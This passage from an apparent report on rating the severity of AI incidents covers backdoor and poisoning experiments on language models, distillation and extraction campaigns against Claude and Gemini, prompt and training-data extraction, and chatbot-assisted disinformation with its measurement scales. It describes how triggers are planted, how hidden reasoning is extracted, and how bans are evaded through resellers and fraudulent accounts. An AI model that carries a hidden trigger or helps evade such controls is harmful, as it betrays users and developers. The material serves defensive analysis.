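The researchers found the same pattern in two other settings. In the first, they resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. In the second, they fine-tuned two models, training the finished models further on examples, so that they would answer harmful requests followed by the trigger. In both settings, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data. In the fine-tuning experiments, this held even when the researchers increased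 the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

The fine-tuning result may matter more to an ordinary company, which will never train a large model from scratch but may well fine-tune one on its own records. A few hundred planted messages are easy to miss in an archive of 100,000.

All of this is evidence about feasibility. It shows that planting a backdoor takes less text than people thought, and that a larger training set gives little protection. It doesn't show that such an attack has hurt anyone, and the gap between the experiment and a real incident is wide in several places:

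- The researchers put the documents straight into the training data. An attacker would have to get a developer to collect them and would have to get them past any filtering.
- Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and an obvious one. A backdoor that made an agent steal files in particular circumstances might need many more examples.
- The largest model was small by the standards of current commercial ones.
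- Developers give a model further training, including safety training, before they release it. The study didn't test whether the backdoors in its pretrained models would survive this.

The last gap matters most for severity, because a backdoor that disappears before release harms nobody. Souly and colleagues call the earlier evidence inconclusive. One group found that gibberish triggers survived later training, but tested only models of up to 7 billion parameters. Another found that backdoors were more likely to persist in large models, but had not inserted them during initial training. No follow-up published in 2026 appears to have settled the question, and Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack.

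INSS (2026), an Israeli security think tank, argues that poisoning is dangerous to governments because an attacker doesn't need to break into a protected system if an agency will collect the poisoned data or download the poisoned model itself. Its idea of poisoning includes attacks on systems that look up documents while answering, so it overlaps with planted news, which is a form of disinformation. One of its four cases is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot whose behaviour users quickly changed in 2016 by talking to it. Tay was embarrassing, but it is a poor guide to the severity of a backdoor, because everyone could see what had gone wrong and Microsoft could switch it off.

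The case for rating poisoning at the top of the scale rests on what a backdoor could do, and there is little evidence yet from real incidents. A team that finds a backdoor of unknown purpose in a model that other people use should probably still start near the top, because the model's good behaviour on ordinary questions is no evidence of safety. The team can then lower the rating if the trigger turns out to be harmless.

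According to the security company Invicti, OWASP moved poisoning from fourth to fifth place in its 2026 list of risks and widened the entry to cover subverted fine-tuning.

### Copying behaviour and stealing files

One way to steal a model is to break into the owner's storage and download the weights. The thief then has an exact copy, and can run it on private computers without the owner's filters or monitoring and retrain it to refuse nothing. Microsoft treats stolen weights like any other stolen data.

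The other way is to ask the model questions and learn from its answers. If the model is very simple, the answers can reveal its weights. A scoring formula with ten weights and one constant has eleven unknowns, so eleven suitable questions may be enough to solve for all of them if the model returns exact scores. Marshall and colleagues call this equation solving. A large language model has billions of weights and returns text, so copying one usually means imitating its behaviour.

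Model extraction is usually done by distillation. A developer collects answers from a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" model to produce similar ones. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts, and the developer then trains the student to score higher. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation becomes extraction when the teacher belongs to someone else who has forbidden it.

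Microsoft rates what it calls model theft by how confidential the model is:

| Classification of the model's design or weights | Severity of model theft |
|---|---|
| Highly Confidential or Confidential | Critical |
| General | Important |
| Public | Low |

The Low rating makes sense because there is no point in stealing a model that its owner gives away. But it also means that the same set of questions can be rated Critical for one model and Low for another.

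This table may not cover distillation. Microsoft defines model theft as inferring or extracting a model's design or weights, and gives the example of an attacker who makes a "functionally equivalent copy" using only the model's answers. A student model that has learned some of its teacher's programming skill is not functionally equivalent to the teacher, so a strict reviewer could conclude that no theft took place, however many answers the student learned from.

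Model extraction also leaves little to report as a vulnerability, because the attacker uses the service as anyone might and the owner can't fix the weakness without refusing to answer questions. Microsoft's payments don't suggest that it is especially keen to hear about such flaws. It now pays at most $8,000 for a Critical flaw that lets an attacker infer information from a Copilot model, compared with $30,000 for a Critical code injection. In December 2024 the maximum for inferring information was also $30,000, but the awards for manipulating a model's responses have fallen by the same amount, so the cut is weak evidence of how Microsoft views extraction in particular.

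### The distillation campaigns of 2026

In February 2026, three American developers reported distillation of their models within two weeks of each other. On 12 February, OpenAI wrote to a committee of the US House of Representatives about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work and said Chinese companies were using third-party services to get round its access restrictions.

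On the same day, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Google's Gemini models. Gemini normally shows users only a summary of its reasoning. The attackers tried to get the full reasoning, which is especially useful for training another model because that model can learn the method as well as the answer. Google says it recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. It named no company, but said that such attempts came from private businesses and researchers worldwide.

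Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories by name. It reported over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Accused | Target | Reported volume | What the questions sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude | Over 150,000 exchanges | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions |
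| Moonshot AI | Claude | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Reasoning, use of tools, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Claude | Over 13 million exchanges | Coding and use of tools |
| No company named | Gemini | Over 100,000 prompts | Reasoning in languages other than English |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the laboratories went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation with other customers' requests. The totals work out at about 670 exchanges per account, which wouldn't be suspicious for a busy programmer, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of similar questions about one narrow skill, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected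 nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA issued a joint advisory. According to National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model ‘distillation’*, the agencies named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and said distillation of American models had been going on since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". MiniMax, which accounts for most of Anthropic's February total, is not among the four. Anthropic has reported further attacks by seven laboratories in China, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*.

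The four companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the advisory, but a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the accusations unfounded. China's commerce ministry said that they had no legal basis and that distillation was a neutral technique that American companies also used, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published by the state-run Global Times. The ministry promised countermeasures if the United States used the accusations as a pretext to act against Chinese companies.

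These replies mix two defences, that the distillation didn't happen and that there is nothing wrong with it. Anthropic's account of what happened is detailed. The company says it matched request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. But it did not publish the underlying records with its account, so outsiders cannot check its claims, and it competes with the companies it accuses. The second defence is stronger. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that American developers have been accused of training on pirated books and scraped articles. It also cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used a Moonshot model to generate early training data. However, Moonshot's models tend to be open for anyone to download, and nobody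 seems to claim that Thinking Machines used fake accounts.

A security team can classify the incident without settling this argument about distillation. Creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to evade a ban is misconduct either way, and the team can record it as such.

### Who loses when someone copies a model?

Model extraction mainly harms the model's owner. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that it doesn't usually put average users at risk, because the attacks "do not threaten the confidentiality, availability, or integrity of AI services". If someone distils the model behind a company's mail assistant, the assistant works as it did before and nobody outside has seen an employee's mail. The company could rate the incident as negligible and the model's developer could rate it Critical, and both would be right because they are rating different losses.

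The developer's loss is hard to estimate because it depends on how much the exchanges improved the rival model, while the number of exchanges measures only the attacker's effort. Anthropic claims that these laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but gives no measurement. The same problem arose in July, when US officials accused Moonshot of distillation in connection with its new model, Kimi K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers saw a lack of evidence for this, and that some pointed to technical innovations in the model. Even if Moonshot did send Claude 3.4 million questions, that wouldn't show how much of K3 came from the answers.

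Anthropic also argues that extraction can harm people well beyond the model's owner. It says a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so dangerous abilities could spread to people who want to build biological weapons or attack computer networks, and would spread further if the laboratory released the model publicly. This is plausible, because training a model on another model's code improves its coding without necessarily teaching it when the original would refuse. But the campaigns Anthropic described targeted reasoning, coding and tool use, and it doesn't report that any of the resulting models helped with a weapon or an attack, so this harm should be recorded as a possible loss. Stealing the weights of a powerful model would be different, because the thief would get all of its abilities, including those the owner had kept behind filters.

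Model extraction can also harm third parties. Anthropic says that distillers may use stolen payment cards, login details and access keys. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have also been buying logs of conversations that other people had with American models through legitimate accounts. The American developers can't easily stop this, since the questions came from real customers. If those customers didn't know that anyone was selling their conversations, the purchase may be a serious leak of personal data as well as a way to copy a model.

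An attacker can also use a copied model to prepare a further attack. Marshall and colleagues point out that someone with a copy can test attacks on it without the owner seeing, then use the successful ones against the original. This matters a great deal for a model that detects spam, malware or intruders, because the attacker can find out in advance what it will miss, but hardly at all for a model that writes summaries. The owner of a detection model should therefore rate the severity of its extraction by what the model protects.

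On the public evidence, the 2026 campaigns were serious commercial incidents for the developers but minor ones for most of their customers. I am wary of any single severity rating that covers both groups.

### Training data, other users' inputs and system prompts

An attacker who questions a model may want something other than a copy of it. The model may have memorised records from its training data, or have access to what other people have typed, and it usually has a system prompt. Vassilev and colleagues give separate codes to prompt extraction, leaks from user interactions and attacks on training data. (Their index lists model extraction only among attacks on predictive AI, which sorts or forecasts things, although the campaigns of 2026 were all against generative models.)

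Microsoft rates these attacks separately too. The grades below are the highest available, for Highly Confidential or Confidential data.

| What the attacker gets | Highest grade |
|---|---|
| A copy of the model's design or weights | Critical |
| Records from the training data | Important |
| An unknown detail of a person whose record was in the training data | Important |
| Whether a particular record was in the training data | Moderate |
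| A general fact about the training data, such as the share of records of one kind | Moderate |
| Another user's input | Important |
| The system prompt | None (not a vulnerability) |

Some attacks with lower severity grades can still cause real harm. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns that the person has the disease. Microsoft would still rate this Moderate at most.

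The order of the top two rows is harder to defend. Microsoft rates copying a company's confidential model as Critical, but getting the model to reproduce patients' medical records as only Important. The company loses an advantage, while the patients permanently lose their privacy. Microsoft could justify a lower rating for one record, because a model is a single valuable asset and reconstruction tends to yield individual records. But the rating can't rise above Important however many records the attacker reconstructs. A hospital that borrowed this scale should probably reverse the two rows.

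One kind of theft can also lead to the other. According to Marshall and colleagues, an attacker who has recreated a model can study the copy to recover information about its training data. Copying a model trained on private records may therefore harm people other than its owner. Like a backdoor, memorised data is also hard to remove. A filter can stop the model from printing a record, but the record's influence remains in the weights until someone retrains the model.

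System prompts are the easiest of these to extract and, for Microsoft, the least important. OWASP's position is fairly close to Microsoft's, even though its 2026 list has an entry that covers them. The entry, Hidden Context Exposure, replaces System Prompt Leakage and includes any background information that the operator gives the model without showing it to the user. According to a summary by the training company SecureFlag, developers should assume that users can discover all of this text, and the real risk comes from putting passwords in it or relying on the model to enforce important rules, rather than from its wording.

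The severity of a leaked prompt depends on what it contained. If the mail assistant's prompt only tells it to be polite and keep summaries under 100 words, the leak is useless to anyone. If the prompt includes a working password for the mail server, the company should rate the incident as it would if an employee had posted the password online. Microsoft's exclusion doesn't clearly address this case, though a reviewer could presumably treat the password as an ordinary disclosure.

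Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, gives another reason to care about prompt extraction, because attackers increasingly map a system's logic, tools and restrictions before they attack. Meiri was writing for Akamai, which sells a product to detect such probing, but the point is reasonable. It supports treating an extracted prompt as a warning, and perhaps looking at what the same user did next. It doesn't make the extraction itself severe. If a model is instructed in its prompt to show payroll messages only to the personnel department, and nothing else keeps other employees out, an attacker who extracts the prompt learns exactly which instruction to get round. The serious flaw is the missing access control, which was there before the leak.

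## How is the severity of disinformation judged?

Disinformation may involve no flaw for an engineer to find and fix, such as a missing access control. Someone asks a model for a false news story, the model writes it, and any harm falls on readers who have never used the model. To rate that harm, a team has to look outside its own systems, at how far the story spread and what people did because of it.

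### Three sources of false content

People sometimes use models to produce disinformation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes operators who had ChatGPT write articles and comments, which they posted through fake accounts. The model's provider can see the prompts and the social media company can see the accounts, so neither sees the whole operation. OpenAI began investigating one operation after a lead from Meta, which removed the operation's Facebook Pages. A refusal or a ban may not end a campaign. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister, but the campaign seems to have gone ahead without its help.

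A model can also repeat disinformation that somebody planted in its sources. The user is innocent in this case, so the provider won't find anything suspicious in their account. Auditors can detect the problem by asking chatbots about claims known to be false. The provider or a search company can then exclude or label the sites responsible, but that won't be enough if the false articles are already in the training data. Disinformation of that kind overlaps with model poisoning.

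Finally, a model can generate a falsehood that nobody planted or asked for. This is misinformation, and it becomes disinformation only if someone spreads it knowing it is false.

The table shows where the Coalition for Secure AI and Microsoft would put each case. Some of the placements are a matter of interpretation.

| Case | Who could detect it | Who could stop it | Coalition for Secure AI | Microsoft |
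|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person produces disinformation with a model | Model provider, social media companies, outside investigators | Provider bans the user; social media companies remove the accounts | Misuse and abuse, in the executive summary | Content issue |
| A model repeats planted disinformation | Auditors, provider, search companies | Provider and search companies | Output manipulation, or data poisoning if it is in the training data | Content issue; no current row for poisoned training data |
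| A model states falsehoods unprompted | Users, the company running the application | Provider improves the model; the company checks answers | Unexpected or harmful outputs, in the executive summary | Probably none |

The Coalition for Secure AI makes model providers responsible for robust models and standard safeguards, and the organisations that use the models responsible for filtering and incident detection. This division leaves out social media companies, which can often do the most about a covert campaign. The coalition also expects that monitoring a model's output will detect disinformation. That might catch a crude falsehood, but a well-written false news article looks much like a true one, and its text doesn't reveal who will post it or under what name.

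Under Microsoft's earlier severity table, the grade for a planted falsehood depended on how it reached the model. A false claim planted in training data could have been graded Critical if the model showed it directly to other users. The same claim on a page that the model looked up would have had no grade, even if the user saw the same wrong answer.

### Why the security headings fit badly

One of these covert campaigns would score 0 on CVSS because it caused no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The operators used their own ChatGPT account and didn't read anyone else's data, alter any records or slow the service.

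Integrity is a poor category for an article that was false from its first draft, because nobody has tampered with it. The category fits planted disinformation better, because an outsider has corrupted the model's answer. Even then, an integrity rating measures damage to the system, not how many people believed the answer or what they did next.

Judging severity by the text wouldn't work much better. In an operation that OpenAI called "Fish Food", a user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most popular tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Since the tweets came from the same batch, the difference in followers is a much more likely explanation for the gap in views than the wording.

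Disinformation researchers judge severity by looking at the audience. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* (2025) compares six frameworks and finds that they measure two separate things, the reach of the content and the harm it causes. Only two give clear instructions for scoring. EU DisinfoLab's own Impact-Risk Index rates individual hoaxes, while the Breakout Scale, which OpenAI uses in its threat reports, rates whole operations.

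### The Breakout Scale

Nimmo (2020) wrote *The Breakout Scale* to help investigators compare influence operations while they are still running. He defines an influence operation as an at least partly covert effort to influence public or political debate and decisions. It needn't involve falsehood, and some of the most damaging operations on his scale leaked genuine documents.

Ideally, investigators would measure whether an operation changed people's minds, but they cannot easily separate its effect from everything else that influences opinion. They also seldom know what the operators wanted. In May 2016, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, secretly arranged two opposing rallies in Houston. Fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim protesters and about 60 counter-protesters came, and nobody was hurt. The operators may have been pleased with the turnout or disappointed by the lack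 of violence.

Raw audience figures can mislead too. News outlets reported that up to 126 million American Facebook users may have seen the agency's posts, but that figure doesn't measure how often they saw them and excludes other platforms.

Nimmo tracks whether a message spreads. Operators plant it at an insertion point, such as a Facebook group, and a breakout happens when it spreads organically from there to a new community. The more barriers the message crosses, the higher its category.

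| Category | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The message stays in one community on one platform | A Polish operation in 2017 that produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died out within hours |
| 2 | It spreads on one platform, or appears on several without spreading | A pro-Chinese network on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter whose posts drew reactions only from its own accounts |
| 3 | It spreads to several communities on several platforms | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before the mainstream media reported it |
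| 4 | Mainstream media carry it | A false story about Qatar's World Cup preparations, which Reuters briefly reported |
| 5 | A celebrity or politician repeats it | The actor Woody Harrelson sharing a claim that 5G networks might worsen the spread of COVID-19 |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | The 2016 leak of Democratic Party emails, after which the party's chair resigned |

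A category describes an operation at one moment, so an operation can move down the scale as well as up. The scale also doesn't depend on who is responsible, so an investigator could apply it to a model's unintentional error if enough people repeated the error.

Category 6 combines actual consequences with possible ones. The Houston rallies qualify because one invitation said people should feel free to bring firearms, even though the event was small and peaceful. Nimmo recommends treating any call for violence as an imminent threat until proven otherwise, and allows later analysts to lower the rating. That is a sensible way to set priorities, but the later rating is better for comparing severity.

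### "No Bell", step by step

One of the operations in OpenAI's February 2026 report is "No Bell", which probably originated in Russia. Its operator used ChatGPT to write about African politics, usually praising Russia and criticising Ukraine, Britain and the United States. One article argued that Angola's president should win the Nobel Peace Prize, and the operator said the article was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team.

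Judged by its Facebook activity alone, the operation would be Category 1. Its Pages posed as African news outlets, but one had only about 3,000 followers when Meta removed it, and three newer ones had almost none. The operator also got articles onto news websites, so the operation appeared in several places and is Category 2. Category 3 requires the content to spread on several platforms, but OpenAI describes very little impact on social media.

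OpenAI nevertheless rates the operation at the low end of Category 4 because of the news articles. Many appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a University of Bergen graduate. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline, including one in South Africa's Sunday Independent, but no credible evidence that he exists. His photograph matched the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. OpenAI doesn't report that any celebrity repeated the articles or that any government acted on them, so the operation doesn't rate above Category 4.

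The rating is debatable, because No Bell could be a Category 2 on a strict reading of Nimmo's definition. A news site that publishes an article submitted under a false name may be another insertion point rather than a breakout. The definition also requires a traditional outlet to carry the message in its main form of publication, such as a printed newspaper or a broadcast, so an article on a website may not count. OpenAI's looser reading is probably more useful, because people who trust a newspaper don't know how an article got into it.

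OpenAI published two more sets of ratings later in the year, in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

| Operation | Audience | OpenAI's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Tech and Tariffs | Little or no engagement, only on X | Category 1 |
| International Burke Institute | Few views for most posts; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low Category 3 |
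| Fish Food | A linked Telegram channel with 1.4 million subscribers | High Category 3 |
| Trolling Stone | Facebook Pages with a few hundred followers; articles on Argentinian news sites | Low Category 4 |
| No Bell | Facebook Pages with up to 3,000 followers; articles on African news sites | Low Category 4 |

So No Bell ranks above Fish Food, although Fish Food had a far larger following. This makes some sense, since a news site can bring a message to people who would never subscribe to a Russian Telegram channel, and can make it more credible. But the categories only show which barriers a message has crossed, so they don't measure how many people saw it, let alone how many believed it.

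### Chatbots and the Pravda network

A chatbot's answer may reach only the person who asked for it, so the Breakout Scale doesn't suit planted disinformation very well. Auditors have instead measured how often chatbots repeat false claims.

The best-known case is Pravda, a network of about 150 websites that published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the sites mostly republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), who work for the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, concluded in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the network was trying to influence chatbots rather than human readers.

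NewsGuard tested 10 chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025, according to United24 Media, a Ukrainian news site. All 10 repeated some of the disinformation, and seven cited Pravda sites directly. NewsGuard put the overall rate of repetition at 33 per cent. It doesn't give the number of prompts in its public summary, so it's hard to judge how precise that figure is.

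A chatbot that cites a Pravda page has probably just found it through a web search. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) instead attributed the chatbots' output to their training data. The difference affects severity because a provider can block a website much more easily than it can retrain a model.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five closely matched obscure Pravda stories. The researchers ran each prompt in four separate instances of every chatbot, in both Manchester and Bern, to allow for random variation and location:

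4 chatbots × 2 locations × 4 instances × 13 prompts = 416 responses

Only 21 responses, or 5 per cent, supported the disinformation. Gemini had the highest rate, at 13.5 per cent. Thirty-four responses (8 per cent), nearly all from Copilot, referred to Pravda sites, and four of these used the sites to support a false claim. Most of the others warned that the claims were unverified or linked them to disinformation, but about a third presented Pravda as one side of conflicting reports, which could make it look respectable.

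The two rates aren't directly comparable because the studies used different chatbots and prompts, and widely debunked claims should be easy for a chatbot to reject. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, for not publishing its full prompts or coding scheme, and for mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. Their own study was small, English-only and limited to a single day.

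Alyukov and colleagues also question whether anyone successfully manipulated the chatbots. References to Pravda came overwhelmingly in response to narrow prompts about things that reliable outlets hadn't covered. They attribute the references to "data voids", in which a chatbot uses poor sources because it can't find good ones.

This is a plausible account of how the falsehoods get through, but it is weak evidence against deliberate planting. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many gaps that nobody else has, whether or not its owners planned to, and the researchers accept that people sometimes create data voids artificially. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* also found that Wikipedia contributors had cited the network's sites, and that answers from ChatGPT and Gemini included Pravda content without disclosing the network's links to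 Russia.

The explanation matters more for the response than for severity, because a user who believes a false answer is equally misled whichever explanation is correct. Search companies could put warnings on poorly covered topics, and news organisations could report on them, but blocking Pravda would leave the gap for another network to fill.

To rate the severity, a team would also need to know how often people ask questions like these. If one user in 10,000 does, a chatbot that fails 33 per cent of the time would mislead at most about one user in 30,000, and one that fails 5 per cent of the time about one in 200,000. If one user in ten does, both shares are a thousand times larger. Alyukov and colleagues think such questions are rare, and suggest that AI companies publish aggregated data on how people use chatbots.

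### Slow effects and small audiences

Reach is also a poor guide to operations that take a long time to work. The International Burke Institute presented itself as a community of experts based in Israel, but ChatGPT users in Russia were promoting it. OpenAI sampled 36 articles linked to its experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. The institute also published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI thought this infrastructure was more significant than the audience because the operators could expand it later. That is reasonable, but it is a forecast. The low Category 3 rating will have missed the main danger if journalists start quoting the index in two years, but it will have been about right if nobody ever does.

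Disinformation can also be severe when it reaches few people, if those people are its targets. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement described a huge effort to silence dissidents, which included a fake obituary for the activist Jie Lijian and operators who posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that their public statements were illegal. In one update, the user recorded over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 had more than 300 shares or comments. Judged by reach, the operation was weak. But a threat from a fake official only has to reach the person it targets, and the user claimed that some dissidents had posted less or given up entirely. OpenAI couldn't verify all of this, and didn't assign the operation a Breakout category.

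*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale works for operations meant to go viral, but not for those that don't need wide exposure. Anthropic had made a similar point in April 2025, after it found a business using Claude to run fake personas for political clients. The paper's proposed replacement would consider how well operators have become part of a community, individual conversations between people and AI systems, and information held in the models.

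The Breakout Scale covers part of this problem. If a false report persuades one minister to change a policy, the operation is Category 6 however few people saw it. But investigators have to learn of the policy change and connect it to the report. EU DisinfoLab notes that proving such an effect often requires research with human subjects, and that most frameworks don't clearly separate actual from potential impact.

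Analysts can also overstate severity. Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their own influence to justify their budgets, and that panic about disinformation can reduce trust in reliable news. Nimmo's scale may add to the problem. He counts hostile coverage as a breakout because it can still bring a message to new people, so a newspaper that exposes a minor campaign could raise the campaign's category.

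It is better to record reach separately from confirmed harm. In a network connected to the Tech and Tariffs campaign, fake accounts on X falsely claimed that their ChatGPT data had been compromised. OpenAI found no sign that the claim spread beyond X or that any genuine account with a large following repeated it. A company in that position could record Category 1 for reach and separately list any customers who left because they believed the claim.

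## Why is it hard to rate policy-violating outputs consistently?

When a model breaks its provider's content rules in a private conversation, a reviewer may have little to rate except the text. With an influence operation, investigators can also trace activity across accounts and estimate the audience. Content rules cover everything from crude insults to usable advice on building a weapon, and a log that lists both only as "violations" doesn't show which is urgent.

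An output can break a rule without causing harm. A chatbot that recites a page of a novel, for example, may break its provider's copyright rule without hurting anyone who reads it. Harm can also occur without an obvious violation. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a Microsoft study of how models treat disabled people, describes a model that answered a blind user's ordinary cooking question by telling them to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was done. In the study's tests, about 14 per cent of the answers to everyday questions like this were harmful.

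The request is also an unreliable guide to whether an output violates policy. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compared labels on requests with two people's judgements of the complete exchanges. Across 1,050 cases, the labels matched one person's judgements 61 per cent of the time and the other's 57 per cent. Most of the mismatches were safe answers to malicious requests. A provider that counts forbidden requests therefore measures what users ask for, which may be quite different from what the models produce.

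### Policies and context

Providers define policy violations differently. Berlin and Swanda (2026) tested the effect of this at the technology company Cisco in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. They had GPT-5.4 label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a widely used test set from 2024, under each of six definitions, including published ones from OpenAI and Meta. Because the model and conversations stayed the same, any difference in the labels came mainly from the wording of the definitions.

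Two definitions of hate speech led to different labels in only 3 to 20 of every 1,000 conversations, depending on which two were compared. For non-violent crime, the range was 209 to 587. Most definitions of hate speech share a simple test, which is whether the text targets people for a protected characteristic such as race. "Non-violent crime" can include copyright infringement, drug manufacture and hacking, and a one-paragraph definition doesn't settle which of them belong. A company that switches to another provider's definition could therefore see its recorded violations rise sharply even though its users get the same answers as before.

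Communities also differ in what they consider acceptable. In *Harm is not Universal* (2026), annotators judged AI-generated images against guidelines defined by particular communities. Kim and colleagues note that some disabled people prefer "person with a disability" and others "disabled person", so a rater can't judge such wording without knowing the community.

The same words can also do different amounts of harm. In another of Kim and colleagues' examples, a user with agoraphobia, an intense fear of places such as the outdoors, receives a list of everything that could go wrong outside. The list feeds the user's anxiety, but the leader of a hiking club might find it useful. A reviewer who sees only the list can't tell which reader received it.

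### How often do people agree?

Analysts also disagree about software flaws, as EchoLeak's two scores showed. For harmful text, researchers have measured the disagreement directly, usually with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Kappa is 1 if two raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance.

The audit in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* shows why the correction matters. Two people labelled the 1,050 exchanges as harmful or safe, and they agreed on 92.57 per cent. But both thought most exchanges were safe. The first marked 161 as harmful and the second 103, and if they had assigned those labels at random they would still have agreed 77.87 per cent of the time. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

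(0.9257 − 0.7787) ÷ (1 − 0.7787) = 0.664

Researchers commonly call a value like this "substantial", but it may still disappoint an incident team. The totals imply that both raters marked 93 exchanges as harmful, and that only one of them marked another 78. So when at least one rater saw harm, both did only 54 per cent of the time. An incident team rarely reviews ordinary conversations that nobody has complained about, so its rate of agreement will be closer to 54 per cent than to 93 per cent.

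Raters agree less on harder material. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had people rate borderline requests that an automatic filter had misjudged. They used a four-point scale, and even after the researchers reduced it to two classes, kappa was 0.55 across 945 pairs of raters and 225 requests. Kim and colleagues had two people label each of 525 answers as harmful or safe. The average kappa was 0.31, and the raters disagreed on 143 answers (27 per cent). They agreed most about physical harm and stereotyping but hardly agreed about pity (kappa 0.09), although all of them had relevant expertise and personal experience of disability.

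*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) found much stronger agreement in ratings of how harmful answers were, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a similar statistic that can handle more than two raters) of 0.799. But raters of one model's answers still disagreed noticeably at the severe end of the scale, where disagreement has the most practical consequences.

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) examined where people disagree on a scale of harmfulness. In the study, 100 people in the United States rated the same 150 requests from 0 to 100. DICES, a 2023 dataset, had also collected ratings from varied groups, but Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline cases. Raters disagreed most about requests of medium to fairly high harmfulness. One request that divided them asked what academic literature records about self-harm.

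Some of the disagreement was systematic. People who had more experience of abuse online tended to give higher ratings, while more educated, male or liberal raters tended to give lower ones. But these and other personal traits explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings, compared with 27 per cent for the content of the request. Replacing one panel with another would probably shift the ratings somewhat without turning them upside down. (The study covered requests and not answers, so it says little about how people judge a model's actual wording.)

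People seem to find it easier to rank harms than to score them. When Kim and colleagues' four raters scored the harmfulness of 175 prompts from 1 to 5, their median scores ranged from 2 to 4, yet they put the categories of harm in almost the same order. Scores like these can be used to rank harms, but whether a prompt falls above a fixed cutoff may depend on how strict the rater is.

### Models as graders

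A provider with millions of conversations can't have people read them all, so researchers and companies use models as graders. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) checked model graders on country-specific requests, *MHSafeEval* (2026) on counselling dialogues, and *IndicSafe* (2026) on prompts in South Asian languages.

| Study | What the model graded | Sample | Kappa between person and model |
|---|---|---|---|
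| *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* | Complete exchanges | 1,050 | 0.83 with one person, 0.67 with another |
| *XL-SafetyBench* | Results of jailbreak attempts | 500 | 0.65 |
| *XL-SafetyBench* | Cultural sensitivity | 250 | 0.72 |
| *MHSafeEval* | Counselling dialogues | 100, minus those that a person marked neutral | 0.33 with one person, 0.39 with another |
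| *IndicSafe* | Several kinds of harmful content | 5 per cent of the data | 0.56 for ambiguous prompts, 0.71 for harmful instructions |

These figures are similar to those for two people, so a good model grader can be about as reliable as a second human reviewer. The counselling result looks worse than it is because nearly all the dialogues were harmful. The model and the first annotator agreed on 87 per cent of the dialogues, but chance alone would have produced about 80 per cent agreement.

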